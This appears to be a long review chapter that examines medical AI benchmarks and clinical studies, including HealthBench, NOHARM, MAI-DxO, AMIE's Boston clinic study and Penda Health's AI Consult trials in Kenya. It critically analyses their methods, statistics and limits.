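Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, object that benchmarks like HealthBench use language models to generate both the cases and the marking rules. Doctors wrote HealthBench's marking rules, so that part of the objection does not apply to it. But models did help to produce many of the conversations, and OpenAI made both the grader and the models it most wants to compare.

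In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that uses conversations between clinicians and a model, and launched it alongside a free version of its chatbot for US clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a physician's review of the benchmark, describes 525 tasks built with 190 physicians, at least three of whom checked each example. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In May OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the model performed nearly as well as the company's best across its health tests overall.

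These comparisons with doctors probably favour the models. Doctors rarely write replies that cover every point on a long checklist, whereas developers train models to give full answers. OpenAI also designed the test, built the model and reported the result.

### NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Stanford and Harvard, designed the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* around the harm that advice could cause. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and removed identifying details. Unlike most exam questions, the cases keep much of the uncertainty and many of the gaps in the original letters, although specialists made small changes to 61% of the cases.

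The researchers then asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how badly a wrong choice might harm the patient. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was, so the severe counts are conservative.

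Appropriate care for a simple urinary infection includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, but not opioids, an advanced scan or a trip to the emergency department. A model can make an error of commission by recommending something harmful, or an error of omission by leaving out something the patient needs.

The benchmark's Safety score gives a mild error 1 point, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, and caps the total for a case at 25:

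Safety = 1 − harm points ÷ 25.

If a model omitted the urine test and added a needless scan, and raters graded the first error as moderate and the second as mild, it would get 6 harm points and a Safety score of 76% for that case. One severe error reduces the score to zero. On HealthBench, by contrast, points gained elsewhere in a reply can offset those lost for dangerous advice.

Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. These are rates of potential harm, since no patient received the advice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and three of the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, now have stronger successors.

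Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of errors in general, but omissions were only 50.2% of all harmful errors. The test's design explains part of the high share, since omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even for a program that picked actions at random. The remaining difference still matters when a doctor is relied on to catch a model's mistakes, because a missing test is harder to notice than a wrong drug written on the page.

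Wu and colleagues found that safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint, which they measured as the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. OpenAI's models tended to recommend only what was clearly justified, and so missed necessary actions. Instructions that made GPT-5 less restrained raised its Safety score, but the same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a great deal.

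The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always reassured the patient and did nothing else. It made a severe error in 29 of the 100 cases, a larger share than any model. Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was potentially more harmful than every model they tested. That is true of the number of cases affected, but the two weakest models each made about 40 severe errors in total, compared with the adviser's 29, because they made more errors per affected case.

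Ten internal medicine physicians answered a subset of 30 cases, using the internet and reference works but no AI. On Safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest model. The average model was 15.6 points better than the physicians at including every important action. The physicians were generalists answering questions that other generalists had sent to specialists, so the result supports using a good model for a second opinion while a patient waits for a specialist, but it doesn't show that a model could replace the specialist.

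Scores on older benchmarks were poor guides to these results. Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with ratings on LMArena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. Each benchmark therefore accounts for only about 40% of the variation in Safety. MedQA scores had no statistically significant correlation with Safety, so a hospital that chose a model by its MedQA score would learn little about how often the model's advice could hurt someone.

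### OpenEvidence and other retrieval products

Many doctors now get answers from products that search medical literature before replying, the best known of which is OpenEvidence. Advertising funds it, and US clinicians can use it for free once they verify their profession. Its answers draw on journal articles and guidelines, with citations that a doctor can open. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate, from one of OpenEvidence's own announcements, that over 100 million Americans would be treated in 2025 by a doctor who had used such a tool.

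NOHARM has no result for OpenEvidence. Wu and colleagues approached seven companies that sell retrieval products to clinicians, but only AMBOSS and Glass Health offered suitable access and agreed to take part. LiSA 1.0, the AMBOSS product, was among the five best systems on severe harm and had the highest completeness score, recommending every important action in 67.1% of cases. However, its rate of severe harm was statistically indistinguishable from that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without a medical library.

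LiSA was more useful as a checker. Wu and colleagues had one model write the advice and one or two others revise it to remove possible harm. In the best combination, the open model Llama 4 Scout wrote the advice, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA revised it in turn. The top five three-step combinations scored 8 points higher on Safety than the top five single models. Combining models from different companies worked better than having one model check itself, presumably because different models make different mistakes.

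### Can models reason towards a diagnosis?

Findings published in 2026 seem to conflict on how well language models diagnose. Rao and colleagues found that models are good at naming the final diagnosis but bad at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Teams at Microsoft and in Boston reported that models did better than physicians on difficult cases.

Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, from differential diagnosis through tests and final diagnosis to treatment, and at each stage the model chooses from a list of options. Medical students marked the answers, giving full credit only if a model chose every correct option and no wrong one. Every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the facts, according to Mass General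 Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. But the models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis.

The marking rule explains much of that figure. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get all eight right only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). On the study's separate accuracy measure, which appears to give partial credit, models scored about 21 points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis. That is still a clear weakness, but a much smaller one. Rao and colleagues interpret the weakness as a habit of settling on one answer too early. The failure rate alone can't confirm this, because a model also fails if it adds one unlikely condition to an otherwise perfect list.

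They combined the five kinds of question into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracy on each kind along one of five spokes, joined the points and divided the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the plot are a₁ to a₅, this comes to

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5.

A model that was 90% accurate on everything would therefore score 0.81. Rao and colleagues argue that the score shows differences between models that accuracy does not, since the models ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 on the score but only from 0.81 to 0.90 on accuracy. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying the accuracies together, because squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models in almost the same order.

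In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, making them gather the facts themselves. The model being tested sees two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper generates one that fits the case, since a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A separate model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and accepts minor gaps if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The researchers also add up the cost of the tests, plus $300 for each visit to a doctor.

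The MAI-DxO system instructs a single general model to play five doctors in turn. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for mistakes. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

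One case concerned a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, used on its own, investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing a total of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With MAI-DxO's instructions, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

By itself, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850. The standard version of MAI-DxO cut the cost to $4,735 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the instructions, but almost all of the lead over physicians came from o3 itself.

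That lead depended heavily on the rules for the physicians. In the 2025 preprint, 21 general physicians averaged 20%, but the researchers barred them from looking anything up because the original cases were online. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) summarises the peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published in October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83%, against 22% for physicians without references and 36% for those with textbooks and the internet, so access to references cut the gap from 61 points to 47. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%, a gap of 33 points. The lead remains large, but none of the physicians was a specialist in the disease concerned or could ask a colleague, as a doctor with such a patient normally would.

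*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2024) tested an older model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, and gave it all the available information at once. In 143 cases from the same journal, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The version published in *Science* (2026) adds 76 patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, when staff knew least, the model identified the diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients, so its size is uncertain.

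Differences between the tasks explain much of the contradiction with Rao and colleagues. Brodeur and colleagues counted a differential as a success if it included the true diagnosis, whereas Rao and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key for the MSD cases. A list of ten conditions that ranked the right one fourth would succeed under the first rule but could fail under the second. Nori and colleagues did not score the differential at all. Rao and colleagues also had no physicians answer their questions, so nobody knows whether doctors would have matched the key more often.

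Newer models do better within each study. On 70 cases from an earlier study of GPT-4, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. In the study by Rao and colleagues, models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. The age of the models cannot explain why that study's findings were more pessimistic, since it included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than o1-preview. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning modes off, which kept several models from performing at their best and may explain some of the difference.

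### The same illness in a different patient

A model can score well on average and still treat some groups of patients differently. The clearest test is to change the patient's background while keeping the medical facts the same. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. One version did not describe the patient's background, and the others added a label such as race, income, housing or sexuality. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health.

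The labels changed the models' advice. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and basic tests or no tests more often for those labelled as low- or middle-income. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the reviewing physicians thought necessary.

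Because only the label differed between versions, differences in illness cannot explain these results. Some labels could matter medically. Homelessness, for example, affects whether a patient can recover safely at home. But the researchers found that neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning justified differences of this size. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Rao and colleagues found no consistent difference between male and female patients, but they compared different cases instead of changing the patient's sex within the same case, so their study was much less able to detect bias.

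### What the tests leave out

HealthBench grades a single reply, before the patient responds, so it cannot predict what members of the public will do with the advice. NOHARM covers outpatients whose doctors had time to write a letter, so its results may be a poor guide to emergencies or hospital inpatients. Specialists answering such letters can normally open the patient's chart, but the models could not. The MSD cases test models without web search, guidelines or calculators, all of which a hospital product might include.

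Every patient in the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases that Microsoft used has a serious condition. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person or order a brain scan for someone with a tension headache. Such patients are common in ordinary practice, and needless tests can injure them. The cost figures also leave out patients' pain, risk and waiting.

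The emergency cases from Boston come closest to practice, but the model worked from written records after the event. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time. It did not examine anyone or interpret a scan, and EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that the researchers want trials with patients before hospitals use such a system. Someone had also already decided what to write in the records, whereas a model that talks to patients has to find that information itself. Microsoft plans to test this next at Beth Israel Deaconess, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

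## AMIE: from simulated consultations to a Boston clinic

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google research system that interviews a patient by text and then proposes a list of possible diagnoses. Most of the benchmarks in the previous section gave the model facts that a doctor had already collected. AMIE has to collect them itself, from someone who may not know which symptoms matter. Google tested it for years with actors, then with patients at a Boston clinic, in a study that appeared in 2026.

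### Practising on simulated patients

Google's researchers taught AMIE to interview patients by training it partly on consultations generated by language models, a method called self-play. They did this because, as *The LLM Will See You Now* explains, the available transcripts of real consultations leave out many medical situations and are full of interruptions and unexplained references.

In self-play, one model played a patient with a particular condition and AMIE played the doctor. Another model, the critic, read the conversation and commented on AMIE's part, and AMIE then repeated the consultation with those comments in its prompt. The researchers added the improved conversations to the fine-tuning material, trained AMIE again and used the new version to produce the next batch. AMIE could practise on far more conditions this way than the transcripts covered, but the model playing the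 patient probably described symptoms more neatly than most people do.

AMIE also prepares each reply in steps. It summarises what the patient has told it and which conditions seem likely, drafts a response, then checks and revises the draft.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, compared this first version with 20 primary care doctors. The test followed the format of an objective structured clinical examination, in which medical trainees see actors who play patients. For each of 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India, an actor had one text consultation with AMIE and another with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE also did better on 30 of the 32 criteria that specialist physicians rated and 25 of the 26 that the actors rated.

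Those counts make the lead look broader than it was, because many of the criteria overlap. An actor who finds a consultation polite will probably find it empathetic too. The format also suited AMIE, because the doctors had to type to a stranger in a chat window, which few of them do at work, and could not see, hear or examine the patient.

### Repeat visits, oversight and video

Later versions of AMIE depend less on retraining. The version in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, with no medical fine-tuning. Instead, it searches the web and criticises its own drafts.

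The first AMIE handled one conversation at a time, but many illnesses need treatment that changes from visit to visit. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) compared a new version with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. They used Gemini's capacity for very long inputs to give the model authoritative clinical material. AMIE's treatment plans were non-inferior to the doctors', meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a margin the researchers had set. At the first visit, AMIE's plans were more appropriate overall and included better follow-up. The doctors closed the gap at later visits but did not beat AMIE in any area. A press release from the journal, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes AMIE and a separate system, MIRA, as performing at least as well as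 physicians.

Google also tested a version of AMIE, called g-AMIE, that may not give individual medical advice. It takes the patient's history, then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews both and decides what to tell the patient. In simulated consultations, g-AMIE gave the supervising doctor better histories, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other primary care doctors working under the same restriction.

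In August 2026, Palepu announced a version of AMIE that holds consultations by live video (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Video could let the system notice a rash or laboured breathing that a patient doesn't mention. The video study, like the studies of repeat visits and oversight, took place in simulated settings.

### The set-up in Boston

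The clinic study took place at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers released the results in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). The patients had booked urgent care appointments, which at this practice are prompt visits about a new problem rather than emergency department visits. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit.

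This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 without medical fine-tuning. Its software led the conversation through five phases, from gathering the history to presenting possible diagnoses and next steps as topics for the patient to discuss at the appointment. Between messages, the system kept a working list of diagnoses with a probability for each. It also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers stored for later analysis and did not show to the patients or their clinicians.

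A physician watched every conversation live. The patient joined a secure video call and shared the screen, while the physician kept their own camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else;
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant emotional distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient had written;
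- the patient asked to stop.

The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, paused recruitment while hospital staff read the transcripts, then resumed without changing the protocol. After 50 conversations, AMIE's replies became slow because the research computers were overloaded, so the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller and faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected the switch to reduce performance only slightly.

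### Who took part

The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. It also excluded anyone without a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician needed to see the patient's screen.

The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits booked during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to participate. Of these, 114 signed the consent form and started a chat, and 100 finished one. Of the other 14, seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because AMIE's system failed. The researchers removed the last two after one raised a pregnancy-related matter in the chat and the other a mental health problem. The clinic's records gave different reasons for both visits, so screening patients by the reason they gave when booking would let some excluded cases through.

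Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments. One was outside Massachusetts, where state law did not allow the planned video visit, and the other had recovered. Neither came to harm. The analysis covers the remaining 98, who were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

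### No safety stops, and some corrections

The physicians did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but they sometimes stepped in. The March version describes three such cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it described a patient's past surgery as upcoming.

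The count is higher in reports of the peer-reviewed version. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, calls the needed additions "frequent", which is a strong word for six chats in 100. If six is correct, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%.

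Without a supervisor to make these corrections, nobody would have checked the first patient for an emergency or told the second when to go to hospital before the appointment. The clinician might have covered both points then, but the appointment could be five days later.

### What zero events in 100 can rule out

A record of no safety stops does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all such conversations would need a stop. If the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

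(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%.

If the rate of stops were above 3%, more than 95 of every 100 studies of this size would have at least one. At a rate of 1%, 100 conversations would pass without a stop 37% of the time, so the result is compatible with that rate. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

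| Conversations without a stop | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If the clinic had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent visits, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stopped conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The change of model weakens the result further. Only about 50 conversations ran on each version of Gemini, so the upper bound rises to nearly 6% for someone who plans to use just one version and doubts that the two are equally safe.

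The bound also applies only to events that a supervisor would recognise, among patients like those in the study, so it does not cover a mistake that looked reasonable on the screen and caused trouble a month later. The patients knew a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful. The researchers suggest this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online, and such challenges can make a model's answers less safe.

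The study provides no evidence of how often AMIE would miss an emergency, because the researchers had screened out patients who needed emergency care and none of the participants turned out to need it.

### Diagnoses

Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists read the patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list. Two physicians then compared the list with that diagnosis and counted a match if AMIE had named it or something very close.

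AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three entries in 73 cases (75%) and came first in 55 (56%). Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, confirms the 90% figure for the version in *The Lancet* but describes it as the share of cases in which AMIE "got the diagnosis right". That is too generous, because the list could run to seven conditions and its first entry was wrong in 44% of cases.

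The final diagnosis was uncertain for many patients. A test such as a scan or a blood sample confirmed it in only 46 cases. In the other 52 it rested on a clinician's judgement, often because the problem went away by itself. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, so its suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers later used to score AMIE. AMIE scored somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, as we would expect if that had happened, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Its accuracy stayed high in the cases that a test confirmed, which are better evidence.

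AMIE's confidence did not help identify its mistakes, because it rose as a conversation went on whether or not the final list of diagnoses was right. When AMIE succeeded, it usually had good candidate diagnoses from the first exchange and improved them with further questions, but more questions did not help in the cases it got wrong. The researchers compare this to premature closure, a common error in which a doctor settles on an explanation too early. They conclude that showing clinicians the model's reasoning would be unlikely to improve the clinicians' diagnoses.

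### Treatment plans

The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the same patients. Attending physicians handled 62 of the 100 appointments, residents (doctors still in training) 26 and nurse practitioners 12. Eight internists rated the diagnoses and plans, three for each case, without knowing which were AMIE's. To hide the source, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one and had Gemini rewrite all the plans in one format.

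The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. They judged the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE tended to consider more conditions, and ruling them out takes more tests. This was reasonable, because it could not examine the patient or open the medical record. The clinicians could do both, and could also read AMIE's conversation with the patient.

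The absence of a significant difference is weaker evidence than the non-inferiority result of Saab and colleagues, because this study did not test whether AMIE stayed within a margin set in advance. With 98 patients, a moderate difference in either direction could have gone undetected. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases), compared with the 50% expected by chance. A rater who recognised AMIE's style may have scored it more kindly or more harshly.

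Since nobody acted on AMIE's plans, the safety ratings for them are physicians' opinions of a document, like the harm ratings for Med-PaLM.

### Patients and clinicians

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation and remained better after the appointment. Most rated AMIE as polite and good at listening, and most would use it again. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. In interviews, patients asked for clearer explanations of where their data went.

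The Boston patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier simulated studies, especially on trust, perhaps because actors have no real medical secrets to protect and don't have to live with the advice. Physicians who read the Boston transcripts also rated AMIE higher than the patients did on empathy and on understanding the patient's concerns, so expert ratings of a transcript may overstate how well a conversation went.

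The clinicians returned 60 surveys about individual visits. In 16, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's conversation or summary beforehand. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts. In 33 of the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful for preparing, and in one they found it somewhat harmful. Those interviewed compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They also said that patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which left more time to discuss treatment.

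In 25 of the 44 surveys, clinicians said the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. The study does not show whether those changes were improvements. Several supervisors warned that clinicians might rely on AMIE too much or fixate on its first suggestion, the same automation bias seen in the experiments with planted errors.

### The case for a study without a comparison group

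The Boston study had a single arm, so every participant used AMIE. This design can show whether patients will finish such a conversation, whether clinicians find the result useful, and what practical problems and common failures occur. Determining whether AMIE led to earlier diagnoses, fewer tests or better health would require a comparison group.

The researchers defend the design as a test of feasibility. Their main questions, registered before the study, were whether the conversations would be safe and good, and how people would experience them. They consider 100 patients enough to answer these questions. Earlier studies of such systems with real patients had used old records or covered narrower uses, such as advice lines and intake before a specialist visit. AMIE suggested diagnoses directly to patients, so the researchers wanted a physician to watch every exchange before they tried a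 larger study. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, likewise present the work as a step towards testing AMIE in real care.

It made sense to run a small study before a large trial. A large trial would have been hard to justify if patients had abandoned the chats or supervisors had needed to stop one in ten, and 100 conversations were enough to show that a rate that high was very unlikely. The researchers go further and conclude that conversational AI can be safe for patients with most urgent care complaints, but their evidence comes from one hospital, from patients screened in advance and from conversations that a physician watched and sometimes corrected. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

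The researchers call for larger comparative studies in other kinds of clinic. Researchers in Kenya have run a randomised trial of a different kind of tool, which advises clinicians.

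## Clinicians advised by a model: the AI Consult trial in Kenya

AI Consult is a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Unlike AMIE, it does not talk to the patient. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship. They see everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no doctor to consult. Researchers have tested it on real patients in two large studies. In the first, reviewers found fewer mistakes in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. In the second, a randomised trial, the researchers could not show that patients recovered more often.

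### How the tool works

AI Consult is a specialised system built around GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that Penda did not retrain. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda replaced it in January 2025 with a version that runs in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer version in detail.

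The record system calls GPT-4o whenever the clinician fills in and leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The prompt contains everything entered so far except the patient's name and other identifiers. It also describes Penda's clinics and local diseases, summarises the relevant treatment guidelines, and gives examples of notes that should trigger each level of alert. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is of little use once the clinician has moved on.

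A green response appears as a tick and means the model found no problem. A yellow one appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red one opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from the prescription.

Penda sets the alert thresholds by changing the wording and examples in the prompt. If the tool raises too many alerts, clinicians start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. Penda made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a reason for a red alert because a safe diagnosis depends on them. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them all would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians usually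 write, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

The timing of the advice also mattered. Penda first tried running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

### Fewer mistakes in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI then compared 39,849 visits, according to the paper's abstract, but the two groups in its detailed results total 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

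After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that reviewers found a meaningful fault in the treatment plan in about 57% of visits without the tool and still in about 49% with it.

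The improvement also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the fall in diagnostic and treatment errors was small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed a clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, offered coaching, and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues in acting on alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the system recorded alerts without displaying them. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

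A more serious weakness is that the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but does not record the answer will look careless to a reviewer. A reminder from the tool to record it would remove that apparent error without changing the patient's care.

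The researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes. The models' ratings generally showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings did, perhaps because clinicians had learned to write notes that a model would rate highly. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such random disagreement is more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one, but it makes the exact percentages less meaningful. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

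Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool helped patients recover. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would carry it over to the next patient.

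The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the tool.

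Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the tool. From the raw counts it is

(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08,

where 4,591 and 4,560 are the numbers of patients whose treatment did not fail. The researchers' main result, however, was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw counts slightly favour working without the tool, and the adjusted figure favours working with it. Neither is clearly different from no effect.

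The adjustment takes account of differences between clinics and between clinicians. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the direction of a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

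At each clinic, treatment fails a quarter less often with the tool. But most of the patients treated with the tool attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without it, so the combined figures make the tool look harmful.

The two groups were also spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. This imbalance can distort the totals, and so can individual clinicians, because one who sees many very sick patients adds many failures to one group. The researchers' statistical model therefore estimates the tool's effect while allowing each clinic and each clinician a different underlying failure rate.

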